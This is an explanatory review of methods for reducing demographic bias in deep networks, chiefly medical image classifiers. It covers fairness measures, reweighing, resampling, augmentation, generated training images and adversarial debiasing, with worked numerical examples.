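# Reducing demographic bias in deep networks: data and training methods, and when their effects generalise

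## Demographic bias in deep networks and how it is measured

Deep neural networks learn to make predictions from large numbers of examples. When the examples are data about people, such as X-rays, photographs or health records, the trained network often makes more errors for some demographic groups than for others. This is called demographic bias. Researchers have proposed many ways to reduce it by changing either the data or how the network learns from them. Medical imaging has become one of the main areas for testing these methods, because several large public collections of scans record patients' sex and age, and sometimes their race.

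A well-known study of chest X-rays, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), trained a standard image network on three public American collections, separately and combined (707,626 images in all). The network predicted a set of diseases and a "no finding" label, which means that none of the diseases is present. The study measured the underdiagnosis rate, which is how often the network gave "no finding" to patients whose labels showed a disease. In the collection from a Boston hospital, the only one with data on race and insurance, this rate was higher for Black and Hispanic patients, women, patients under 20 and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. False alarms in healthy patients were rarer in the same groups, so the network's errors leaned towards calling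 these patients healthy rather than just being more frequent. If a hospital uses such software to decide whose scan a doctor reads first, an ill patient labelled "no finding" waits longer.

Newer systems show similar gaps. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, examined a network that learns from X-rays paired with written reports and needs no disease labels. On 666 X-rays, it detected three conditions about as well as board-certified radiologists or better, but its rate of missed disease varied more between demographic groups than theirs did. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) describes a model that, when set to correctly clear 90% of people without cancer, found a smaller share of cancers in Black than in White Americans. Differences in clinical risk factors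 did not explain the gap.

### Training, representations and three points of intervention

A classifier of this kind takes an image and returns a score. A score at or above a chosen cut-off, the decision threshold, counts as a positive call. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until the scores fit the known answers. Plain training, whose technical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the network f that makes the average error

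(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

as small as possible. Here xᵢ is the i-th of n images, yᵢ is its true label, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label. Nothing in the formula refers to groups. Du, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Deep Learning*, describe the consequence: a network that cannot fit every group equally well will fit the majority. If a group supplies 5% of the images, halving its error rate from 20% to 10% lowers the overall rate by only half a percentage point.

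The network turns the image into a list of numbers, the representation, from which its last layer computes the prediction. Besides information about the disease, the representation usually contains information about sensitive attributes, the characteristics such as sex, race, age or skin type that define the groups under comparison. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues gave their network only images, but leaving a sensitive attribute out of the input is a weak safeguard. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a model can often reconstruct the attribute from other features.

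Researchers measure this demographic encoding with a probe. They freeze the trained network, compute its representation for many patients, and train a separate, simple classifier to predict the attribute from that representation. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) applies linear probes to 15,000 patients and scores each patient with a probe trained on other patients. Probe performance is usually reported as AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Yang and colleagues obtained 0.92 for sex and 0.78 for Black race from their network's representation, while radiologists who looked at the same X-rays did little better than guessing on race. A high probe score shows that the representation contains the information, but not whether the disease prediction depends on it.

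How much a network can encode depends on the images themselves. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, use the term subgroup separability for the ease with which one can predict the attribute from the input. They trained classifiers to do so on eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, and the AUROC ranged from 0.64 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. Separability matters because the probability of a label y given an image x is a mixture over the groups a:

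p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) · p(a | x)

If the image reveals a person's group, one term dominates, and the network can in effect apply a different rule to each group. Otherwise, it applies the same blend of the groups' rules to everyone.

Developers can try to reduce bias before, during or after training. Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by showing the network more images of a rare group. In-processing changes the training itself, for example by adding a penalty for unequal errors. Post-processing changes how the finished model's outputs are used, for example by giving each group its own threshold, which requires knowing each patient's group. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 341 publications on tabular data and found that 123 used pre-processing, 212 used in-processing and 56 used post-processing, with some using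 more than one.

### Where the bias comes from

The simplest source of demographic bias is a shortage of training examples from one group. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained networks on chest X-rays while varying the share of women in the training data from 0% to 100%. They kept the training set the same size and the number of cases of each disease equal between the sexes. When only a quarter of the images came from one sex, the average AUROC for that sex was significantly lower than under balanced training. Networks trained on equal numbers of men and women did about as well on each sex as networks trained on that sex alone.

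More images of the missing group would cure a shortage. Other biases lie in the relation between images and labels, and a network that fitted its training data perfectly would reproduce them. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, separate the features of an image that the disease causes, X_Z, from the features that reveal the patient's group, X_A. A dataset is unbiased in their sense if the group features add nothing once the disease features are known:

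P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z)

Three kinds of group difference break this condition.

Groups can differ in prevalence, the share of people who have the condition. Jones and colleagues use skin lesions as an example. If racial groups have unequal access to dermatology clinics, disease rates in the dataset will differ by race, and the network will learn to raise or lower its scores accordingly. Groups can also differ in how a disease presents. If one region refers patients for ultrasound later than another, the same illness will look more advanced in its scans. Groups can also differ in how cases are labelled. Many large X-ray collections use software to extract labels from radiologists' reports, and if it worked better in English than in Spanish, patients at Spanish-speaking hospitals would get less reliable labels. An image network could then detect traces of each hospital's scanner and use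 them to reproduce the labelling errors. Such a trace is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable connection with it elsewhere.

All three can arise in a single task. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives the example of a chest X-ray classifier with sex as the attribute. The data may contain a larger share of ill men than of ill women, doctors may diagnose one sex later, or hospitals may use different labelling rules for men and women. In each case, plain training produces a network that relies on sex.

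That reliance is sometimes justified. Age is a real risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, and a network that ignored the signs of age in a brain scan would predict less accurately for everyone. Jones and colleagues suggest imagining the setting in which the model ought to work and asking whether the link between group and label would persist there. Plain training is appropriate if it would; otherwise the link needs correcting. They give pairs of examples, one fair and one unfair, that are statistically indistinguishable. The data alone therefore cannot settle the question, and every debiasing method rests on an assumption about how the dataset came about.

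The opening case shows how much that assumption matters. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that differences in prevalence could produce the same gaps. In CheXpert, the Stanford collection, "no finding" applied to 7% of White and 9% of Black women over 40, but to 15% and 21% of those under 40, and a single threshold for such different groups will give different error rates. They also objected that if doctors had missed disease in Black patients, the test labels would contain the same mistakes as the training labels. A network that copied the mistakes could then look fair, while one that recognised the missed disease would appear to make errors. Bernhardt and colleagues did not conclude that the networks were fair, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already warned that their labels might carry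 clinical bias. They also held that unequal underdiagnosis harms patients even when prevalence explains it. The cause of the well-documented gap in errors against the recorded labels remains unresolved.

### Measures of fairness

Let Y be the true label, Ŷ the model's call, R its score and A the group. Demographic parity requires that every group receive positive calls at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

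Hardt and colleagues raised two objections to it. A lender could satisfy it by accepting creditworthy applicants from one group and arbitrary applicants from the other, as long as the percentages matched. And where the groups truly differ in prevalence, it rules out even a model that is always right. They proposed equalized odds instead, which compares only people with the same true label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1

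For y = 1, this makes the true positive rate (the share of ill patients whom the model detects) equal across groups, and for y = 0 it does the same for the false positive rate (the share of healthy patients whom the model wrongly flags). Equal opportunity requires only one of these rates to be equal. Hardt and colleagues' definition uses the true positive rate, while medical studies use the rate of whichever error does more harm. A missed illness is a false negative when the positive label is a disease, but a false positive when the positive label is "no finding", so the underdiagnosis rate in the opening case is a false positive rate.

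If a network's representation has the same distribution in every group (marginal invariance), any prediction computed from it satisfies demographic parity. If the distribution is the same across groups among people with the same true label (class-conditional invariance), any such prediction satisfies equalized odds. Many in-processing methods aim for one of these two conditions.

Calibration by group concerns what a score means:

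P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, for every score r and group a

If a risk score is calibrated across groups, 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the condition in every group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) treats calibration as important but insufficient. Suppose a lender scores applicants by zip code alone. Black and white applicants within each zip code default at similar rates, but Black applicants tend to live where defaults are common. The score is calibrated for both races, yet a reliable Black borrower in one of those zip codes gets a poor score because the neighbours often default.

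AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, can also measure fairness when computed separately for each group. However, it can miss differences that appear once a threshold is set. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) found no significant race difference in AUROC within either of two hospitals for any of 117 chest X-ray models, although 107 of the models had unequal false positive rates at one hospital.

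A fairness gap is the difference between groups in any stated measure, such as the false negative rate. Suppose a screening model finds 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another. Lowering the first group's rate to 70% would close the gap, but the only effect on patients would be more undetected cancers. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call it levelling down when a method narrows a gap by making predictions worse for the better-served group, or for all groups, without helping the worse-served one. They argue that this can rarely be justified, least of all in medicine, and propose minimum acceptable rates for every group. Many studies guard against levelling down by reporting worst-group performance, the result in the group where the model does worst, which does not improve when predictions for another group get worse.

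### An example with two groups

In a hypothetical example, a model is tested on two groups of 1,000 patients each, with prevalences of 30% and 10%. In both groups, it has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 300 | 100 |
| Ill patients with a positive call | 240 | 80 |
| Healthy patients with a positive call | 70 | 90 |
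| All positive calls | 310 | 170 |
| Share of positive calls that are right | 77% | 47% |

Equalized odds holds exactly, but demographic parity fails, since 31% of group 1 and 17% of group 2 receive a positive call. The positive predictive value, the share of positive calls that are correct, also differs. A positive call is probably correct in group 1 but slightly more likely to be wrong than right in group 2. Negative calls are less reliable in group 1, where 60 of the 690 patients the model clears are ill (8.7%), compared with 20 of 830 in group 2 (2.4%). Overall accuracy is also lower in group 1, at 87% compared with 89% in group 2, so which group is worse served depends on the measure.

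The differences follow from the prevalences, so retraining cannot remove them while keeping these error rates. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) contains a general proof of such a conflict. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found it in their own data. Women and younger patients had higher underdiagnosis rates, but their "no finding" calls were wrong less often.

The example also assumes that the disease looks the same in both groups. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that under this assumption, any model that uses only the image satisfies equalized odds, however accurate or inaccurate it is. If the disease looks different in the two groups, even the best possible predictor will generally have different error rates for them. A gap in error rates is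 therefore a reason to investigate how the groups differ, but by itself it is weak evidence that the training went wrong.

### Same-source and external tests

Most studies set aside a random part of their dataset and test the trained model on it. In this same-source test, the patients are new, but the hospital, scanners, mix of diseases and labelling habits are the same as in the training data. An external test uses data from another hospital or collection.

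The two can differ sharply. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained a network on the Stanford X-rays to predict "no finding". Its false positive rates for women and men differed by 0.1 percentage points on held-out Stanford patients and by 3.2 points on patients from Boston. The rate was higher in Boston than at Stanford for both groups, by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men.

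Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, traced a similar failure to its causes. They trained a model to recognise skin conditions on 12,024 American cases. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on American test cases and 12.86 points on cases from Colombia. The Colombian patients were older, and some conditions were more or less common among them than among American patients of the same age and sex. The images also differed between patients of the same age and sex with the same condition, partly because the Colombian cases tended to include more photographs. An equalized-odds gap is sure to stay the same in a new place if the inputs from people of the same group with the same true label have the same distribution in both places, but these data did not meet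 that condition.

A debiasing method can fail in the same way. It narrows the gap produced by the training hospital's prevalences, scanners and labels, but these differ at other hospitals. Resampling Stanford's data to balance disease rates between the sexes does not change the rates in Boston's data. Conversely, a network that can no longer use a shortcut may predict worse at the training hospital, where the shortcut still works, and better at a hospital where it does not. In a same-source test, that method would appear to fail.

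## Methods that change the training data

Some pre-processing methods change how much each existing image influences training, others distort the images, and the newest generate images of nonexistent patients. Researchers designed the oldest methods for small statistical models on tabular data, and some of these work less reliably in deep networks.

### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, proposed giving each training example a weight that depends on its group a and its label y:

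w(a, y) = P(a) · P(y) / P(a, y)

The weight for each combination of group and label is the share of the data it would have if group and label were unrelated, divided by its actual share. Combinations that are rarer than expected get a weight above 1, and training then minimises the weighted average error.

Suppose a training set matches the earlier example, with 1,000 patients in each group and a prevalence of 30% in group 1 and 10% in group 2. Half of the patients belong to group 1 and 20% of all patients are ill, so if illness were independent of group, ill members of group 1 would make up 10% of the data. They actually make up 15%, so each gets a weight of 0.10/0.15, or 0.67.

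| | Patients | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, ill | 300 | 0.67 | 200 |
| Group 1, healthy | 700 | 1.14 | 800 |
| Group 2, ill | 100 | 2.00 | 200 |
| Group 2, healthy | 900 | 0.89 | 800 |

Both groups now have a weighted prevalence of 20%. Kamiran and Calders also described a cruder method, called massaging, which achieves the same result by changing labels. Here it would relabel 100 ill patients in group 1 as healthy and 100 healthy patients in group 2 as ill. Changing labels can make sense if they record biased hiring decisions, but it would introduce errors into biopsy results.

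Their tests used census-type tables and small classifiers. On American income data, deleting the sex column barely changed a decision tree's bias. The gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have high incomes was 16.48 percentage points with the column and 16.65 without it. A resampling version of reweighing, which duplicates or drops borderline cases first, cut the gap to 3.32 points but lowered accuracy from 86.05% to 84.3%.

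Reweighing corrects only the link between group and label. It leaves the groups' relative sizes unchanged, so a group that supplies 5% of the images still has 5% of the total weight. It also gives all images with the same group and label the same weight, so it doesn't address differences in how a disease looks in the two groups, and it assumes that every label is correct.

If the difference in prevalence is real, the weights introduce an error. For example, if a patient's scan reveals the group but nothing about the disease, the true risk is 30% in group 1 and 10% in group 2, but a network that fitted the weighted data perfectly would output 20% for both. The network would then no longer be calibrated by group. Reweighing therefore suits only datasets in which the link between group and disease results from how the data were collected.

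Another problem is that weighting examples can have little effect on deep networks. A small model cannot fit every example, so the weights influence which errors it makes. A large network can often classify all its training examples correctly, which leaves few errors for the weights to influence. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights affected networks early in training, but that the effect faded with further passes through the data as long as the network could separate the classes. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the values passed between layers. However, neither offers a principled way to set the strength of the weighting.

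In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained mathematically why the effect of the weights fades, based on the kind of solution that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, tends to reach. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes methods that adjust the weights during training instead of fixing them beforehand. The weights in the table above determine what training minimises, but the finished network may reflect them only weakly. The same difficulty can affect training objectives that give more weight to the worst-off group.

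### Resampling and Bias Mimicking

Resampling changes how often each image appears in training. The simplest form draws equally from each demographic group, which addresses a shortage of images from one group. It would change nothing in the two-group example, because the groups are already the same size. To remove the link between group and label, a developer has to balance the combinations of the two.

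Undersampling discards images until every combination of group and diagnosis is as small as the smallest. In the example, this leaves 100 patients in each of the four combinations and discards 1,600 of the 2,000. Oversampling repeats images until every combination is as large as the largest, so each of the 100 ill patients in group 2 appears nine times in every pass through the training data. Both methods also raise the prevalence of illness to 50% in each group, so the network's risk scores will be too high unless the developer corrects them afterwards.

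Repeating the 100 scans adds no information about how the disease varies between patients. A large network can lower its training error on them by learning incidental details that identify each scan, such as the position of a marker or the outline of a particular rib. It then performs little better on new patients from the same group. Networks learn from small batches of images, so giving the 100 scans a large weight instead means that a batch containing one of them will change the network abruptly.

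*Bias Mimicking* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2022) tries to avoid both wasting images and repeating them. It makes one reduced copy of the dataset for each label. Each copy keeps every image with that label and removes images with other labels until every label has the same mix of groups.

In the two-group example, 75% of the ill patients come from group 1. The first copy keeps all 400 ill patients, all 700 healthy patients from group 1 and 233 of the 900 healthy patients from group 2, so that 75% of the healthy patients also come from group 1. The prevalence in this copy is 30% in both groups. The second copy keeps all 1,600 healthy patients, all 100 ill patients from group 2 and 78 of the 300 from group 1, which gives a prevalence of 10% in both groups. This always works, because if the group mix is the same for every label, then P(a | y) = P(a), and Bayes' rule gives

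P(y | a) = P(a | y) · P(y) / P(a) = P(y)

Each copy trains its own output, which separates one label from the rest, while all the outputs share a single representation. Training uses every image, and no image appears twice in the same copy. The outputs are trained on copies with different prevalences, so their scores are not comparable. Qraitem and colleagues therefore freeze the representation and train a new last layer on the original, unbalanced data. This assumes that the representation retains little of the unwanted link, since the last layer could otherwise relearn it.

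Qraitem and colleagues tested Bias Mimicking on three tasks with photographs of faces and one with images of objects, measuring accuracy on rare combinations of group and label. Average accuracy on these combinations was 69.2% with plain training and 87.0% with Bias Mimicking. Simple undersampling raised this accuracy from 66.3% to 88.5% for recognising blond hair, but only from 82.8% to 83.7% on the object images. They suggest that discarding data is harmless when the task is easy and plenty of images remain.

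Bias Mimicking needs a group label for every training image and at least some examples of every combination of group and class. If all the ill patients in a dataset come from one group, the method cannot balance the groups. The tests used images from the same collections as the training data, and none of the images were medical.

### Augmentation and shortcuts

Augmentation alters images during training so that the network rarely receives exactly the same one twice, which makes memorising them harder. RandAugment, a widely used method, picks a few operations at random from a fixed list, such as rotation, shearing and changes of contrast, and applies them at a set strength. Mixup blends two training images and their labels:

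x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.7, the network receives an image that is 70% one patient's scan and 30% another's. If only the first patient is ill, the correct output is 0.7. This discourages abrupt changes in the score between one training image and another.

Neither method uses information about demographic groups, so either can improve average performance without narrowing the gaps between groups. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2024) used RandAugment as a comparison in a study of skin images. RandAugment helped the network detect high-risk conditions in patients from the training source, but on an external dataset it did not improve detection, and it widened the gap between the sexes.

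Other augmentation schemes target a suspected shortcut. If a network recognises a patient's race from subtle patterns in a chest X-ray and uses it to predict disease, distorting those patterns might force the network to rely on signs of the disease instead. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, tested this idea on 194,359 X-rays from 44,953 patients at the Boston hospital. They rotated images by up to 90 degrees, sheared them, shrank them to as little as 40% of their size and applied a fisheye effect. They knew of no earlier use of augmentation for this purpose in medical imaging. The method needs no demographic labels.

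They first trained networks to predict race, age and sex, with and without the distortions. They then trained networks to detect ten findings and compared the gaps between groups on held-out patients from the same collection.

| | Race | Age | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC when predicting the attribute | 17% | 16.4% | 0.6% |
| Error-rate gap, original images | 0.055 | 0.208 | 0.027 |
| Error-rate gap, distorted images | 0.052 | 0.179 | 0.021 |
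| AUROC gap, original images | 0.040 | 0.114 | 0.010 |
| AUROC gap, distorted images | 0.035 | 0.125 | 0.014 |

The error-rate gaps narrowed by 5%, 14% and 22%, but the uncertainty is much larger than these changes. The 95% interval for the race gap was 0.010 to 0.100 before and 0.007 to 0.097 after. The AUROC gaps for age and sex widened slightly, and the average AUROC across the findings fell from 0.744 to 0.724.

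Wang and colleagues found less demographic information in the representations of networks trained on distorted images, but their results give little reason to think that this caused the smaller error-rate gaps. The distortions hid race best and sex hardly at all, yet relative to its size, the gap shrank least for race and most for sex.

The same distortions can help without retraining. When Wang and colleagues averaged the original network's predictions over twelve distorted versions of each test image, the error-rate gap for race fell to 0.047. In their tests on brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, training on distorted images cut the error-rate gap between age groups from 0.273 to 0.128. That result comes from 243 test scans in a collection of only 272 patients.

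### Generated images for rare groups

A generative model can produce new images instead of altering old ones. Most recent work uses diffusion models, which are trained to remove noise added to images. To create an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. If its training images come with descriptions, a user can request a particular combination, such as a woman with fluid in the lungs. Researchers hope the model can combine what it has learned about a disease from common groups with what it has learned about how a rare group looks.

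Ktena and colleagues trained a diffusion model, requested images with equal numbers from each demographic group while keeping the overall frequency of each disease, and trained a classifier on a mixture of real and generated images. The training objective was

α · (average error on real images) + (1 − α) · (average error on generated images)

The share of real images, α, was chosen by performance on a validation set. For skin images, the best mixture was 25% real and 75% generated.

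The researchers trained the skin classifier on American cases covering 27 conditions. To test a severe shortage, they limited men, the less common sex in the data, to 100 training cases. They then measured the share of cases of three high-risk conditions, including melanoma, that the classifier detected. Adding generated images for each combination of condition and sex raised this share by 27.3% on American test cases and 63.5% on Australian ones, relative to training on the real images alone. It also narrowed the gap between the sexes in Australia by a factor of 7.5. Oversampling the real images narrowed the gaps only slightly.

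The Australian result is not fully independent, because the diffusion model had learned from unlabelled images from the Australian and Colombian test collections as well as from the American data. A hospital could also train the model on its own unlabelled scans before installing a classifier, but the test does not show how the method would perform at a hospital that had contributed no images.

The chest X-ray experiment was stricter because both the generator and the classifier learned only from the Stanford collection, and the researchers tested the classifier on 17,723 images from the US National Institutes of Health. On these images, the average AUROC for five conditions rose by 5.2% in relative terms, and the gap between the sexes narrowed by 44.6%. The external images had no race labels, so the researchers measured the race gap on Stanford images, where it narrowed by 31.7%.

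In this experiment, though, the researchers told the generator only the diagnosis, not the patient's sex or race, so it did not supply extra images of rare groups. The best classifier trained only on generated images. Better demographic balance therefore did not narrow the gaps. Ktena and colleagues suggest that generated images show more typical examples of a disease and fewer of the incidental features that distinguish one source from another. Consistent with this, they found that the skin classifier represented images from different sources more similarly than a classifier trained with standard augmentation did.

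In a third experiment, on tissue slides, the measured gain depended heavily on the baseline. At an unseen hospital, training with both generated images and random colour changes improved accuracy by 48.5% over training without augmentation, but by only 3.2% over training with the colour changes alone.

Jia, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CIPHER*, argue that simply adding images of each disease leaves several sources of bias in place. A sensitive attribute can affect the anatomy visible in a scan, the way a disease looks, the number of patients in the dataset and the mix of diseases within each group. Their method combines four kinds of generated image:

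- a new image of a chosen disease, with no demographic description;
- a new image of a chosen disease in a chosen group;
- a real image edited to change the patient's apparent group but not the disease;
- a real image edited to change the disease but not the group.

To edit a real scan, the system first finds settings that make the diffusion model reproduce it almost exactly. It then changes one part of the written description and regenerates the image, so that most of the patient's anatomy stays the same. In principle, this gives the classifier pairs of images that differ only in demographic group or only in disease.

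Jia and colleagues trained on 14,138 X-rays from Stanford and used 8,347 from Boston only for testing. Their baseline was a classifier trained with extra images of only the first of the four kinds. In Boston, the full method reduced the largest AUROC gap between age groups by 0.038 (35.8%) relative to this baseline, and the largest gap between racial groups by 0.028 (43.7%). These figures imply that the age gap fell from about 0.106 to 0.068 and the race gap from about 0.064 to 0.036. Average AUROC rose by only 0.001. The reductions were smaller on Stanford patients, at 21.8% for age and 32.5% for race.

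The percentages therefore measure the benefit of the extra kinds of generated image, not the benefit over real data alone. The Boston test is still good evidence that the reductions can carry over to a second hospital. The method's largest reported reduction, 61.6% for skin tone on a set of skin images, is weaker evidence because the researchers tuned the generator on all 10,480 images in that collection, including any they later used to test the classifier.

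### Errors in the generated images

Generated images can introduce new errors for some groups. A generator has to learn what a rare group looks like from the same few images that made the group hard for the classifier. Ktena and colleagues warn that it may fail to produce some combinations of disease and group, produce them with little variation, or draw the disease wrongly, in which case the classifier will learn to make confident mistakes. It may also memorise and reproduce images of the few real patients it was trained on. If doctors missed disease in one group, the generator, like the classifier, learns from those incorrect labels.

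Doctors can catch some flaws in generated images by reviewing them. Ktena and colleagues asked three dermatologists to assess 488 generated skin images each. They judged half of the images good enough for a diagnosis, and their first diagnosis matched the condition the generator was asked to show in 56% of cases, close to the 54% that other dermatologists achieved on real images. These figures combine all demographic groups, so a generator could reach them while producing poor images of one group.

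A fair result may also depend on how the user runs the generator. Removing noise in 40 small steps takes longer than removing it in five large ones, and a user can change the number without retraining the model. Raghavan, Singh and Madabhushi (2026), in *Fairness Evaluation for Diffusion and Flow Models Should Account for the Generation*, proved that two groups can have identical outputs at one number of steps and different outputs at another. In their construction, the output for one group stays at zero throughout. The output for the other moves away and then returns exactly to zero, at a speed that varies over time. A procedure with k equal steps reads the speed only at the start of each step, so its errors need not cancel. The groups end up apart by

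K(N − k) / (k²(3N − 1))

where N is the number of steps at which they agree and K sets the scale of the movement. With N = 40 and K = 1, the difference is zero at 40 steps and about 0.012 at five. A larger K makes it as large as one likes.

The proof shows that such a failure is possible, but not that it is common. Raghavan and colleagues ran a small experiment with a model that generates images for two age conditions, using 16 matched random starting points. Cutting the number of generation steps from 40 to five increased the difference between the age conditions by about 63% on one image measurement and reduced it by about 38% on another. They had no clinical reference for judging which values were right, and they do not claim to have found unfairness. But if a developer checks a sample of images made in 40 steps and then produces the training set in five to save computing time, they have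 not checked the images that the classifier will learn from.

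## Adversarial debiasing

Balancing the data can remove the link between group and label, but a network trained on balanced data can still encode the sensitive attribute. Adversarial debiasing, a form of in-processing, is designed to remove that information during training. It trains two networks together. The predictor learns to predict the outcome, such as a disease, while the adversary learns to recover the sensitive attribute from the predictor's scores or its representation. Training adjusts the predictor to improve its own predictions and worsen the adversary's. If even the best possible adversary can do no better than guessing a patient's sex, its input contains no information about sex.

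Adversarial debiasing borrows from generative adversarial networks (2014), in which one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. Edwards and Storkey applied the idea to fairness in their ALFR model, which *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (2025) describes as one of the earliest of its kind.

### One training step

A general version comes from Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*. Their predictor has weights W and a loss L_P, which measures its errors on the outcome. Their adversary has weights U and a loss L_A, which measures its errors on the group. A training step has four parts:

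1. The predictor computes scores for a batch of training examples.
2. The adversary estimates each person's group from the scores.
3. The training procedure changes U to reduce L_A.
4. It then changes W by a small step in the opposite direction to

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_A

The gradient ∇ of a loss is the direction of change in W that increases that loss fastest. Subtracting ∇L_P therefore improves the predictor, as in plain training. The last term has the opposite sign, so it moves W to increase the adversary's errors, with a strength set by α. The middle term is the projection of ∇L_P onto ∇L_A, the part of the predictor's gradient that lies along the adversary's. Removing it prevents the predictor from improving in a way that also helps the adversary.

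Suppose the predictor has only two weights, with ∇L_P = (2, 1) and ∇L_A = (1, 0). Lowering either weight would improve the disease predictions, but lowering the first would also make the group easier to recover. With α = 0.25 and no projection, W would move in the direction (−1.75, −1), which helps the adversary despite the α term. The projection is (2, 0), and subtracting it changes the direction to (0.25, −1). The adversary now gets worse, while the predictor still improves because of the change in the second weight. If α were above 0.5, the step would make the disease predictions worse too.

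### How the true label changes the target

An adversary that receives only the score pushes the predictor towards demographic parity. If a model were always right in the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 patients with prevalences of 30% and 10%, an adversary could guess group 1 for every positive call and group 2 for every negative one. It would be right about 300 ill patients in group 1 and 900 healthy patients in group 2, or 60% of the total. Training would therefore penalise a perfect model.

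For equalized odds, Zhang and colleagues also give the adversary the true label. The adversary can then reach 60% from the label alone, and a perfect model's score adds no information. The adversary can do better only if scores differ between groups among people with the same label, which violates equalized odds. For equal opportunity, the adversary only needs to be trained on people with one of the two labels.

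Zhang and colleagues proved that the predictor satisfies the chosen fairness measure if training converges and an optimal adversary cannot use the score to improve its predictions. Their argument that training should reach this point assumes losses with a convex and concave shape, and they acknowledge that neural networks usually violate this assumption.

In a small artificial test, the inputs were a person's group and a measurement that tended to be higher in one group. Plain training gave each input a weight of 0.7. Adversarial training for demographic parity gave the measurement a weight of 0.6 and the group a weight of −0.6. The model had learned to subtract the average group difference from the measurement, so it gave different scores to people who had identical measurements but belonged to different groups.

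### Results on income data

Zhang and colleagues tested the equalized-odds version on the Adult dataset, which comes from the 1994 US census. The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The last row of the table is calculated from the counts they report.

| | Women, plain training | Women, with adversary | Men, plain training | Men, with adversary |
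|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| All errors | 7.1% | 10.6% | 17.4% | 17.9% |

The adversary nearly equalised both error rates between men and women, and neither remaining difference was statistically significant. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. Levelling down accounted for almost all of the narrowing in the false negative gap, as the model missed 222 more high-earning men than before and only two fewer high-earning women. The false positive gap narrowed partly because more low-earning women received a positive prediction, which might benefit them if it led to a loan offer but not if it led to unnecessary treatment.

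The experiment compared one model trained with the adversary with one trained without it, using test data from the same census as the training data. The predictor was a logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, so the result is weak evidence about deep networks.

### Gradient reversal and DANN

In a deep network, the adversary can receive the representation instead of the score. The best-known method of this kind is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) designed it in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* to train a classifier that worked on two sources of data when only one had labelled examples. Their adversary learned to tell which source an example came from. Fairness researchers use the same method with demographic groups in place of sources.

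A DANN has three parts. An encoder with parameters θ_f turns the image into a representation. A label predictor with parameters θ_y and an adversary with parameters θ_d both take that representation as input. If L_y is the error on the label and L_d is the error on the group, the encoder's update is

θ_f ← θ_f − μ(∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ · ∂L_d/∂θ_f)

where μ is the step size and λ is the strength of the adversary. The label predictor and the adversary each learn to reduce their own error in the usual way. The minus sign before λ makes the encoder learn to increase the adversary's error.

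Ganin and colleagues implement this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes the representation on unchanged in the forward pass and reverses the sign of the gradients in the backward pass. In an earlier description, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), the layer also multiplies the gradients by λ. A programmer can add the layer to almost any network and train all three parts with standard software, which helps explain the method's popularity.

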